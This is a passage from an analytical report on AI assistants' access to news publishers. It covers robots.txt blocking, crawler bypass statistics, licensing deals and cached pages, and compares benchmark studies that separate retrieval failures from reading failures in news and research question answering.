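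This share counts sites on two lists, not the pages an assistant reads. Search engines rank sources, and a good ranking can keep a misinformation site out of an answer even if the site allows crawlers. The shift is also probably smaller for search than for training, because publishers block search crawlers less. Its direction is consistent, though. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of outlets with high factual ratings blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those with low ratings. They also used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, so their result supports the blocking data but not the ratings.

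Lifting the blocks for a test gives an assistant more pages to choose from and improves the average quality of its sources. The test may therefore underestimate how often ordinary users get answers based on poor sources.

### Crawlers that fetch closed pages

Most of the published data on whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt comes from TollBit. The company sells publishers a paywall that charges bots for access, so it benefits when publishers believe that robots.txt doesn't protect them. Its data comes from its own customers, who are unusually restrictive. In June 2025, 73% of one group of them blocked GPTBot.

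PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) explains that TollBit counts a bypass whenever a crawler requests an address that the site's robots.txt file disallows. This includes requests from crawlers such as ChatGPT-User, whose operators don't promise to obey the file.

By this definition, bypasses rose from 3.3% of AI bot requests in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025 (TollBit, 2025). In the last quarter of 2025, they made up 30% of all AI bot requests and 42% of those from ChatGPT-User, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*.

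The increase could have happened without any crawler becoming less compliant, because the same behavior produces more bypasses when more sites add a rule against a crawler. Traffic also moved towards the crawlers that companies exempt from robots.txt. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, TollBit saw visits from training crawlers fall by about 15% and visits from live fetchers rise by about 33%.

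In the first half of 2026, about 15% of the page fetchers that TollBit identified on European sites reached disallowed addresses. Unlike the 30% figure for late 2025, this measure covers only one region and one type of crawler, so the drop doesn't show that bypassing has halved. PPC Land reports that ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and You.com's Youbot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had excluded them.

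Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* gives the sample as 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European. Bots ignored the median European site's rules nearly three times as often as the median North American site's. TollBit also found much heavier scraping in Europe, but Cloudflare and DataDome, which both sell bot protection, didn't see the same regional gap in their data. TollBit's mix of customers may explain some of the difference.

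Academic researchers have found better compliance. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two earlier studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl respected robots.txt. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues describe one of those studies as finding only moderate compliance, with some violations by programs that used another crawler's name. Such programs could also inflate TollBit's figures for the crawlers they imitate.

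These findings are compatible if companies mostly obey robots.txt when they train models or build an index, but often ignore it when a user asks for a page. In that case, lifting a robots.txt block for a test would change what ChatGPT finds through search much more than which pages it can open at a user's request.

### Scrapers and stored copies

An AI company can also get a page without sending its own crawler. TollBit's 2025 report describes services such as Firecrawl, Apify and Zyte, which fetch pages on request and pass on the text. Many scrapers don't obey robots.txt by default (TollBit, 2026). Other companies rent out browsers that software controls remotely and whose traffic looks like that of ordinary Chrome users. Perplexity's Comet browser loads pages from the user's computer, so its requests come from a home internet address.

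Some services fetch web pages for AI assistants through visits that look human in publishers' logs, so publishers have trouble counting them. Bypass rates for named crawlers therefore leave out some of the access that AI systems have to closed sites. Outsiders usually can't tell which assistants use these services, or how often.

AI systems can also reach news agency stories through the outlets that reprint them, because each outlet has its own robots.txt file. In FT Strategies' data, the Associated Press blocks GPTBot on its own site, but that rule doesn't cover a newspaper that prints an Associated Press story. The robots.txt surveys count sites without accounting for copies of the same story elsewhere, so they overstate how much agency reporting AI systems can't reach. They are a better guide to material that only one publisher carries, such as local investigations.

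Assistants also keep copies of web pages. TollBit tested this in 2025 with a page that displayed a new code every second. It asked each assistant for the latest code and compared the answer with the server's records. ChatGPT repeated the same code for about 30 minutes, even to different users, and Gemini did so for about 15 minutes for each user. Claude was still giving the first code when the test ended after 16 days. If a publisher opens its site for a test and then closes it, an assistant could keep answering from a stored copy for some time.

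### Licences and unequal access

Licensing deals give some AI assistants access to sites that block others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that several newspapers, including the Washington Post, Le Monde and Bild, admitted OpenAI's crawlers but blocked those of other AI companies. They attribute this to licensing agreements. By August 2025, OpenAI had signed deals with about 40 publishers, according to TollBit, while Meta had one, with Reuters.

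A publisher's robots.txt file is a poor guide to which AI companies have a licence. FT Strategies compared 30 publicly known agreements between publishers and AI companies with the publishers' crawler rules. TIME allowed the crawlers of its partner OpenAI, but El País blocked PerplexityBot even though the newspaper's owner has a partnership with Perplexity, and USA Today blocked both of Meta's crawlers despite a reported deal with the company. A publisher can send its articles to a partner through a private feed and block all crawlers from its website, including the partner's.

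A survey would count El País as closed to Perplexity, but that might be wrong. A survey could also wrongly count a publication as open, because a licence may cover training but not live answers, or only some of a publisher's titles. Many contracts are confidential, so testers often can't find out what they cover.

Differences in which sites assistants can read complicate comparisons between them. If ChatGPT answers a question well because OpenAI has paid for access to the relevant newspaper, and a competitor answers it badly because the newspaper blocks it, the scores reflect the companies' contracts as well as their technology. That is fair for someone choosing an assistant, since the contracts affect the answers they will get. It is unfair as a test of which model handles news articles more accurately, and opening the sites to all the assistants would help.

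Some sites block AI systems as a step towards licensing their content. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* argues that blocking creates scarcity, which gives publishers leverage to negotiate better deals. Cloudflare sells blocking tools, so it has reason to stress their success. If Cloudflare is right, some sites that are closed today will open to companies that pay, and access will become more unequal even if the total number of blocks falls.

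### Refusals that robots.txt does not show

Active blocking closes more of the web to AI systems than robots.txt suggests, although scrapers and licences have the opposite effect. TollBit reported that its customers' sites sent AI bots more than four times as many redirects and refusals in mid-2025 as a year earlier. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's data, found that sites answered 23.8% of crawler requests in September 2026 with a 403 error. The share of sites that refuse crawlers may be different, because a few heavily visited sites can account for many of the requests.

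Default settings are likely to close more of the web to AI systems. PPC Land reports that since 15 September 2026, sites that newly join Cloudflare have blocked training crawlers and live fetchers on pages with advertisements unless the owner chooses otherwise. Search crawlers are still allowed by default. An assistant could therefore find an article through its search index but fail to open the page when a user asks about it, and the site's robots.txt file might not show the block.

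Cloudflare also now blocks crawlers that combine search with training if a customer has chosen to block training, and it names Googlebot, Google's search crawler, as an example. All 70 publishers in FT Strategies' sample left Googlebot at least some access in July, before the change, so Google's products had an advantage over competitors with separate crawlers. The new rule could reduce that advantage on sites that keep the rule on.

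Some sites are open or closed to AI systems by mistake. Tobitt reported that Anthony Katsur, who heads the advertising standards group IAB Tech Lab, told publishers in January 2026 that many robots.txt files contain typos or faulty settings. A misspelled crawler name leaves a site open to that crawler when its owner believes it is closed.

Websites' terms of service are stricter than robots.txt or firewalls. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite an audit of C4, a large collection of web text that developers use for training, in which robots.txt restricted only 5% of the text and terms of service restricted 45%. Terms of service don't stop a crawler, so they affect an AI system only if its developer follows them.

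### What opt-outs do to training data

Blocks on training crawlers affect the information a model has before it searches the web. Much of that information comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplied more than 80% of the training text for GPT-3 and the first Llama models. Its crawler, CCBot, was blocked by 9.5% of the top million sites in September 2025 and by 41.3% of the publishers in IPTC's data.

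Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for effects of blocking by comparing the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a cleaned English selection from Common Crawl. The share of text from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, and the share from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. The timing fits the spread of blocks, but they don't claim that one caused the other. Common Crawl's choice of pages and the amount each site publishes could also have changed.

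By August 2025, sites had blocked Common Crawl from pages that supplied more than 20% of the text collected before 2024 for FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational material. The quality of educational text had not declined, though the researchers had expected that it might. When they scored samples of FineWeb with the model that had selected the educational text, the share that passed the threshold rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then.

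That result is reassuring about general knowledge, which many sites explain equally well. It is less reassuring about specialized or exclusive material, because the average score can stay high even when a few irreplaceable sources are lost. The score also measures how educational a text is, not whether it is accurate or up to date. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied the training data and did not compare models trained with and without the blocked sites, so the effect on models' answers is still an inference.

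Opt-outs mainly affect material published later, because a new rule in robots.txt doesn't delete the copies that developers already have. Assistants should therefore lose the most information about recent events, for which they most need to search. In FT Strategies' sample, the 16 publishers that block OAI-SearchBot also block GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. If ChatGPT's search doesn't find their latest reporting, its training can't fill the gap unless OpenAI has a licence or finds the same facts elsewhere.

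## Questions about the same news with the blocks in place

AI models can answer most multiple-choice questions about BBC stories even with the BBC's blocks in place. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 90.4% of such questions correctly without ever citing the BBC, because it found the facts in other sources. Models do much worse when they have to write the answer themselves, when few outlets report the detail, or when a user asks which publisher a passage came from.

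The evidence comes from three tests in which no publisher opened its site for the testers. A team based mainly at Stanford University measured how many questions six models answered correctly. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University measured how well AI assistants identified the article a quotation came from. IPPR counted the outlets that assistants cited.

### Accuracy on 2,100 questions from BBC stories

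*Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*, by Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, describes the Stanford test, which ran from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day the researchers collected top stories from six BBC services, in English (for the US and Canada), Arabic, French (for Africa), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 questions per service, each with five possible answers, making 150 questions a day and 2,100 in total.

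The questions asked for details such as exact figures, names, places and dates. One asked why NASA cut short its first launch rehearsal for the Artemis II mission. All six models searched the web with their developers' own tools, and a model got credit for choosing the right option whichever source it used.

| Model | Developer | Correct, multiple choice | Correct, written answers | Answers that cited the BBC |
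|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 95.6% | 78.0–78.7% | 6.9% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 95.0% | 78.7–79.3% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 93.7% | 82–86% | 4.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 90.4% | 75.3–76.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 85.0% | 64.7–66.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 69.0% | 45.3–47.3% | 0.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash came first on questions it had written itself, but the researchers' checks put any advantage from this at about one percentage point.

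According to a footnote in the study's paper, the three models that cite the BBC in under 1% of answers all exceed 84% accuracy. That is true of Claude and GPT-5, but the paper reports 69.0% for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini is older and smaller, so its low score is weak evidence that the BBC's blocks reduce accuracy. Still, the finding that a model can do well without citing the BBC depends on only two models.

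People who ask an assistant about the news don't supply five possible answers. The options help a model whose search has found little, because it can rule some of them out. To measure this, the researchers asked the models the questions for one day, 6 April 2026, with and without the options, and three AI judges graded the written answers. Removing the options lowered accuracy by 16 to 17 points, from 86.9% to between 70.2% and 71.1%, depending on the judge. Gemini 3 Pro lost about 11 points and GPT-4o mini about 22.

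The models' ranking changed slightly in the researchers' figures, although they write that it stayed the same. Claude got one more multiple-choice question right than Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash that day, but did slightly worse than both in its written answers. The written scores are the better guide to what users get, though they come from a single day and Gemini 3 Pro's cover only 100 of the 150 questions.

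Users also make mistakes in their questions. The researchers altered one fact in each of 100 English questions, for example by saying that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died when it was his father who had died. A model had to reject the false claim or recover the correct facts. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 88% to 19%, and Grok 4's fell from 96% to 70%. A test that leaves every publisher's block in place can therefore still overestimate ordinary performance if its questions are clearer and more accurate than the ones people ask.

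The models relied heavily on the web, though not necessarily on the BBC. When the researchers switched off search for four of them on the US and Canada questions, accuracy dropped to between 51% and 61%, a fall of 31 percentage points for GPT-5, the least affected, and 46 for Grok 4, the most. Random guessing would score 20%. The models' training had ended months before the events, so without search they could only guess or reason from what they knew of a story's background.

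### Answers from substitute sources

A model that can't read the BBC's report of an event can often find the same detail on pages from news agencies, newspapers, official bodies or Wikipedia. Claude found the answer to the Artemis II question, a hydrogen leak, on NASA's blog and two news sites. Across the whole test, the models cited English Wikipedia more than any other site.

Substitutes also weaken paywalls. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked four models with web search about 140 articles from seven Canadian outlets. They checked whether each answer covered reporting specific to the article, not just its general topic. This was true of 64% of answers about paywalled articles and 70% of answers about free ones, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

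Most of those answers covered only part of the article's reporting. Substitutes also don't explain the whole 64%, because some models cited paywalled pages directly and reproduced long passages from them. But in a small check of consumer AI products, Bridgman and Owen saw a clear case of substitution, in which Claude found facts that the Toronto Star had reported about a cancelled apartment development and credited them to Toronto Life, which was free to read.

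#### Why most errors come from retrieval

Suzgun and colleagues used three AI models to sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the model had found no page with enough relevant information, which the researchers call retrieval failure. In another 32.7%, it had found a page on the right topic that gave different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right source. The rest included badly formatted answers and cases where a model relied on its own reasoning over what it had read.

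The design of the questions helps explain why the first two causes dominate. Each question asks for a detail from one BBC article, and other outlets may omit that detail or report a different figure. The wrong options are plausible, so a model that reads a related article can easily find one that seems to fit. Reading comprehension matters less because the answer is usually a single fact a model can pick out once it has the right page.

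Substitute sources are scarcest for local stories. Every model did worst on the Hindi questions, where accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. Many of the Hindi errors concerned village-level incidents or statements by people whom English-language media rarely cover. BBC Hindi also published more local stories than the other services, which explains part of the gap.

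On other Hindi questions, the models found English pages with different figures. BBC Hindi reported that 7% of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, but GPT-5 answered 10% after finding an industry website. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), an article by two of the researchers, notes that English-language sources commonly put the share at 10–12%.

This example also shows that a model can lose a mark for using a source as good as the BBC article or better, because the answer key records what the article said. Some of the errors counted in the 32.7% would therefore not mislead anyone. The BBC wrote that the television series Dawson's Creek averaged about six million viewers. Grok 4 calculated 4.95 million from Wikipedia's figures for each season, chose "five million" and lost the mark.

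Other substitutions cause real mistakes. The BBC reported that the Canadian series Heated Rivalry cost less than C$5 million an episode, which it converted to US$3.6 million. Claude found the $3.6 million figure in the Harvard Independent, mistook it for Canadian dollars and chose the wrong option, although two of its other sources gave the limit as five million.

The classification shows that the right page was missing, but not why. A model might have obeyed the BBC's block or searched badly. The proportions are approximate because all three AI judges agreed on the cause of only 54.5% of the errors.

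### Compliance and search quality

The same uncertainty affects the BBC citation rates. A developer whose crawlers obey the BBC's robots.txt will have few BBC pages to cite, however good its search is. Stanford HAI suggests that Grok 4's rate of 28.5% may reflect more aggressive crawling and notes that xAI has no publicly known agreement with the BBC. The study's paper also cites a report by DataDome, which sells bot protection. According to that report, asking Grok to fetch one page produced 16 requests from 12 network addresses, none of them identified as xAI's.

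BBC citation rates are a poor predictor of accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly higher than Grok 4 while citing the BBC about a quarter as often. Claude beat GPT-5 by more than five points, although both almost never cited the BBC. That difference must come from something other than access to the BBC, such as better searches or better use of the pages found.

Gemini's citation rates are less certain than the others because Google's interface returns redirect links that don't show the source's address, and the researchers couldn't trace these automatically. The true rates could be higher than 6.9% and 4.1%. Bridgman and Owen partly solved this problem in their own test by reading the source site's name from the title attached to each link.

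The queries also differed from ordinary use because the researchers sent them through the programming interfaces that software developers use. The apps that most people use may search differently. IPPR found no BBC links in Gemini's answers a few months earlier, so the low rates in February may reflect a difference between the products, a change over time, or the use of only BBC stories for the February questions. Bridgman and Owen sent the same five search questions through the ChatGPT and Claude apps and through the programming interfaces, and found answers of similar quality, but five questions are too few to rule out a difference.

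All the queries came from servers in the United States. Search engines adapt results to the user's location, so a reader in India might get more Hindi sources and more accurate answers than the models gave in this test.

### The Tow Center's test of finding the original article

A substitute source doesn't help someone who wants to know where a passage came from. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, reports how well eight AI search tools identified the sources of news excerpts. The Tow Center chose 20 publishers, some of which blocked AI crawlers, and took excerpts from ten articles by each. It gave every excerpt to every tool, for a total of 1,600 queries, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The testers used only excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results, so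 the task was easy for an ordinary search engine.

The tools gave incorrect answers to more than 60% of the queries. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers and never declined to respond.

Access alone did not produce good answers. No publisher in the sample blocked Copilot's crawler, which Microsoft also uses for Bing search, yet Copilot declined more questions than it answered. The San Francisco Chronicle allowed OpenAI's search crawler, and its owner, Hearst, had a content deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the newspaper's ten excerpts.

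#### Articles from publishers with a block

Some tools identified articles that their crawlers should not have read. Perplexity Pro, the paid version, correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from publishers that blocked its crawlers. The free version identified all ten excerpts from National Geographic, which blocked Perplexity and had a paywall.

Plagiarism Today's *AI Search Fails at Citation* (2025) reports that ChatGPT gave three complete and four incomplete answers about the 70 excerpts from publishers that blocked it. The other 63 answers contained errors. ChatGPT made 134 errors in total, so 71 must have concerned the 130 excerpts from publishers that didn't block it. By this rough calculation, ChatGPT gave right answers for about 45% of the excerpts from open publishers and 10% of those from publishers that blocked it, counting incomplete answers as right.

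Of the three tests, this one comes closest to measuring the effect of a block, because the tool, task and scoring were the same for both groups. The publishers still differed in other ways. Some of the open ones had licensing deals with OpenAI, for example, and some may have been easier to find through search.

A correct answer doesn't prove that a tool ignored robots.txt. USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT found a copy of a USA Today article on Yahoo News. *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Perplexity works with other companies' crawlers and says it has updated its agreements so that they respect robots.txt too. Cloudflare has accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers of its own.

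The Tow Center's testers could read robots.txt files but couldn't see active blocking, so some publishers they counted as open may have been closed. The testers also ran each query only once, although the same tool can give a different answer the next time. The error rates describe the products of February 2025 and are probably a poor guide to current ones, since the models that Suzgun and colleagues tested a year later were much newer.

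### IPPR's count of cited sources

IPPR's data shows which outlets took the BBC's place. In October and November 2025, IPPR put 100 news queries, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google Search. The queries covered topics including politics, entertainment and sport. Google produced an AI Overview for 61 of them. IPPR analysed more than 2,500 links, counting only those within the text of an answer and ignoring repeats. It did not check whether the answers were correct.

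IPPR reported how many answers used each outlet, while Tobitt reported each outlet's share of all links to news publishers. An answer with one BBC link and nine links to other outlets counts fully towards the BBC's share of answers, but only one of its ten links counts towards the BBC's share of links.

| Assistant | Outlet with the most links | Share of answers that used it | Share of news links |
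|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Guardian | 58% | 27% |
| Gemini | Guardian | 53% | 37% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 36% | 31% |
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 52.5% | 41% |

The two measures can rank assistants differently. ChatGPT used the Guardian in more of its answers than Gemini did, but the Guardian made up a smaller share of ChatGPT's news links than of Gemini's. Mixing the two measures could make an outlet's prominence appear to rise or fall when only the method of counting had changed.

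The Guardian's agreement with OpenAI may partly explain its prominence in ChatGPT, where the Telegraph appeared in 4% of answers and the Daily Mail in none. But it can't explain why the Guardian also led in Gemini. The Guardian's articles may be easy for search tools to find and open.

*Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated* (Nielsen, 2026) used IPPR's data to compare how concentrated news sources are in AI assistants and in older routes to news. It measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, the sum of each outlet's squared percentage share, which gives large shares more weight. The Guardian's 37% of Gemini's news links adds 1,369 points, while ten outlets with 3.7% each would add about 137 in total. All four AI tools were more concentrated than search, social media or direct visits to news sites had been in UK data from 2017. Nielsen cautions that the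 older data tracked real users, while IPPR's came from prompts.

Blocks don't seem to be the main cause of this concentration. AI Overviews, which had access to the BBC through Google Search, gave its top outlet a larger share of links than ChatGPT or Gemini gave theirs. The BBC's block probably affected which outlet dominated the answers more than how concentrated the links were.

### Comparing these results with the broadcasters' tests

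In the broadcasters' second test, with blocks lifted, 20% of ChatGPT's answers had a significant factual error. GPT-5 got 15% of its multiple-choice questions wrong with the blocks in place. The two tests have too little in common for us to attribute the five-point difference to lifting the blocks.

| Test | Answers collected | Task | What the testers measured | Access to publishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
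| EBU and BBC | May–June 2025 | Answer general news questions from a broadcaster's sources | Significant issues, as judged by journalists | Blocks lifted |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | Choose a detail from that day's news | Correct options | As usual |
| Tow Center | February 2025 | Find the article behind an excerpt | Correct article, publisher and address | As usual |
| IPPR | October–November 2025 | Answer varied news queries | Sources cited | As usual |

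The tests differ most in their questions. "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" requires an explanation with many claims, any of which could be wrong. A multiple-choice question about last year's tariff revenue has one right answer, which is listed among the options. The models also differ, since the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o during the broadcasters' test.

The choice of scoring method can change a result by more than access plausibly could. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news in 2026. Of the answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% of those same answers contained a factual error.

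The comparison does support a conclusion about citations, because the differences are too large for wording or dates to explain easily. ChatGPT's BBC citation rate was 70% in the BBC's own test and zero in IPPR's, and GPT-5's was 0.2% in the Stanford test. The Stanford result is especially strong evidence because every question came from a BBC story, which should have made BBC pages unusually relevant.

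A rate of 0.2% is about four answers out of 2,100. With the blocks in place, even a much larger test would have given the BBC's journalists too few GPT-5 answers to judge how faithfully the model reports BBC articles.

The Stanford scores also put an upper limit on how much accuracy the models could gain if the BBC lifted its block. Claude got 95.7% of the US and Canada questions right without citing the BBC, so access could have added at most 4.3 points. GPT-5 scored 88.6% on the same questions and could have gained at most 11.4 points. The real gains would probably be smaller, because more than a quarter of the errors across the test had causes other than retrieval. These limits assume the models didn't use BBC pages without citing them.

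The potential gain is larger where substitutes are scarce or the model has to answer without multiple-choice options. In Hindi, Claude scored 82.0% and GPT-5 75.4%, so their scores could rise by at most 18 and 24.6 points. Claude's written answers were about 76% correct across all the languages, so that score could rise by at most about 24 points. The high scores on English multiple-choice questions therefore don't show that the block has little effect on someone who asks an open question about local news in Hindi.

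## Tests that hand the system the right documents

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, correctly answered 93% of a set of hard research questions when testers gave it the documents containing the answers. It correctly answered at most 35% when it had to find the documents itself, using a basic search tool on a fixed corpus of about 100,000 documents.

Researchers supply the right documents to test reading separately from searching. The score is a reasonable guide for users who already have the right document, but it can be far too high for those who rely on the system to find it.

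### Five levels of help

Retrieval researchers test a question-answering system under conditions that range from no documents to live web search. Comparing scores between conditions shows which part of the task is difficult for the system.

| Condition | What the system gets | What the condition tests |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | Only the question | What the model knows from training |
| Gold documents only | The documents that answer the question | Reading and combining the right documents |
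| Gold documents with distractors | The same documents mixed with unhelpful ones | Picking out what is relevant |
| Fixed corpus | A search tool over a frozen collection | Finding the documents |
| Live web | A web search service | Coping with blocks, changing pages and an unknown ranking method |

Testers who don't also run the system without documents can mistake memory for search ability. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of web research, without any search tools. A model that remembers an answer only has to confirm it, so blocking a useful page lowers its score little.

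*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reduces the role of memory by asking about facts published in the 90 days before its questions were written. Without search, every system tested scored below 2%. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. The researchers also had systems search a fixed corpus from which they had removed every document that supported an answer, so a correct answer had to come from memory or a guess.

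### Earlier tests with supplied documents

*HotpotQA* (2018), a set of about 113,000 questions based on pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, popularized the comparison between supplied documents and search. In its distractor setting, the system gets the two paragraphs the question is based on and eight others. In its full-wiki setting, it has to search Wikipedia. The two settings use different test questions because the paragraphs supplied in the distractor setting would reveal what to look for in the full-wiki setting.

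*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) reports that one type of model scored 67.08 in the distractor setting and 38.06 when it had to search, on a 0-to-100 scale of word overlap with the correct answer. The model read each paragraph separately, so its high score in the distractor setting also showed that most questions didn't require combining two paragraphs, though their designers had intended them to.

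These scores are now out of date. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, found that GPT-6.1 Sol answered 89.7% of 204 HotpotQA questions, some of them revised, without documents. Search raised this to only 94.6%, so the questions are now a poor test of a leading model's ability to search.

*SWE-bench* (2023) applied the same idea to software by asking models to fix reported problems in real programs. Models received either the files that the developers' own fix had changed ("oracle" retrieval) or files that shared words with the problem report (keyword retrieval). They did better with the oracle files, but SWE-Llama 13b, a model trained for the task, still fixed only 3.97% of the problems, so a perfect choice of files would have prevented few of its failures.

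Coding models have since become much better. *ORACLE-SWE* (2026), which measures how much different kinds of supplied information help coding agents, puts GPT-5 above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the original problems. Researchers still use the two retrieval settings. In *SWE-Opt* (2026), a test of making programs faster, the oracle condition again supplies the files that a developer's solution changed. An ordinary user couldn't provide this hint, because nobody knows which files a solution will change until someone has written it.

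*Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (2024) introduced FRAMES, 824 questions that each require two to fifteen Wikipedia articles. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 40% without retrieval and 66% when it could search in several steps. The difference measures the total benefit of retrieval, but doesn't show whether the remaining errors came from searching or reading.

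### How BrowseComp-Plus was built and what it found

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built *BrowseComp-Plus*, a test that can separate the two. They started with the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. One question asks for a publication's title, given clues about its subject, its date and the careers of its three authors.

To find the supporting documents, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model the question and the answer, and asked it to find web pages that supported each clue. They dropped 124 questions for which o3 provided no usable evidence, and another 137 for which at least one page failed to download, either because o3 had invented the address or the site was difficult to scrape. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions and approved 830.

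The corpus also needed misleading documents. To find them, the researchers had GPT-4o break each question into about seven simpler searches, then downloaded the results from Google. The final corpus has 100,195 documents. Each question has an average of 6.1 supporting documents, of which 2.9 contain the final answer. Chen and colleagues call only the documents with the final answer "gold", but they supplied all the supporting documents in their test of reading.

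This selection probably makes the test easier than BrowseComp. A third of the original questions are missing, including some whose evidence was on pages the researchers couldn't download. An assistant might have had trouble opening the same pages.

#### Scores with different search methods

Chen and colleagues gave each model one of several search tools. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with a query. Embedding search represents texts as lists of numbers to match them by meaning, so it can find a relevant document that uses different words. The embedding scores below are for the best tool in the test, Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

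| Model | BM25 | Embedding search | Documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | Not given |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | Not given |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |

Changing the search tool more than doubled the scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The choice of search tool still matters for newer systems. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) reports BrowseComp-Plus scores from 77% to 84%, depending on the search method.

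Supplying the documents also hid much of the difference between models. GPT-4.1 beat Qwen3-32B by 10 points when both had the documents, but by 25 points when both had to use embedding search. Someone choosing a research assistant from the supplied-document scores would underestimate that difference.

### Splitting GPT-4.1's errors

GPT-4.1 missed 64.6% of the questions with embedding search and 6.5% when given the documents. Human reviewers confirmed that the documents answered those questions, so a rough estimate is that 6.5 points of the 64.6 came from failing to use the documents and the other 58.1 from failing to find them.

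Part of that 58.1 had another cause. The search tool showed only the first 512 tokens of each result, which is a few hundred words. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its accuracy rose to 43.6%. If every question it answered under a harder condition would also have been correct under an easier one, the results divide as follows:

| Result | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Correct with search and short previews | 35.4% |
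| Correct once it could open whole documents | 8.2% |
| Correct only once testers supplied the documents | 49.9% |
| Wrong even with the documents | 6.5% |

The 49.9% still overstates failure to find documents, because supplying documents also removes misleading results and saves the model from deciding when to stop searching. If a model retrieved the right document but overlooked it, subtraction would count this as a failure to find it.

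*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by recording which documents six newer agents retrieved. For five of them, between 52% and 64% of errors occurred on questions where the agent never retrieved a document sufficient to answer the question. For the sixth, Kimi K2.6, the share was 48%. The subtraction for GPT-4.1 attributes about 90% of its errors to search. These results come from different models as well as different methods, but a record of retrieved documents is the better basis for deciding what to fix.

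Agents still rarely answered correctly without retrieving a sufficient document. On 366 questions where some agents retrieved one and others didn't, those that did answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. Memory could also have helped, because an agent that suspects the answer can search for it by name.

Some failures to use a document were only differences in format. For three of the agents, 18% to 20% of the wrong answers closely resembled the correct one but differed in punctuation, capitalization or added explanation, and a user would often have accepted them.

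The strongest recent result also suggests that improving search is worthwhile. GPT-6.1 Sol missed 34 of the 423 questions in the test by Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues when it had to search for documents. When it was given the supporting documents, it answered 32 of those 34 correctly. The researchers point out that it may have seen some of those documents while searching and reasoned badly about them.

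### Moving from a fixed corpus to the live web

Liu and colleagues also tested four of their agents on the live web. All four scored lower than they had on the fixed corpus.

| Agent | Fixed corpus | Live web | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 64.0% | 10.1 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 61.5% | 7.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 30.5% | 24.7 points |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 42.5% | 9.7 points |

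Qwen3.5 scored higher than Tongyi on the fixed corpus but 12 points lower on the live web.

Differences between the questions may also have lowered the live-web scores. The fixed-corpus test used the 830 questions that had passed checking, while the live test used 200 questions from the original BrowseComp. The live sample probably included questions for which o3 and the students had failed to find evidence. This problem is bigger in other studies. For example, *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (2026) tests agents on BrowseComp-Plus and on the live web with entirely different sets of questions.

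A system's score on a fixed corpus is not an upper bound on its performance with the live web, because the fixed corpus may come with a worse search tool. In the conference version of their paper, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's search service, between its scores with BM25 and embedding search on the fixed corpus.

#### The size of the corpus

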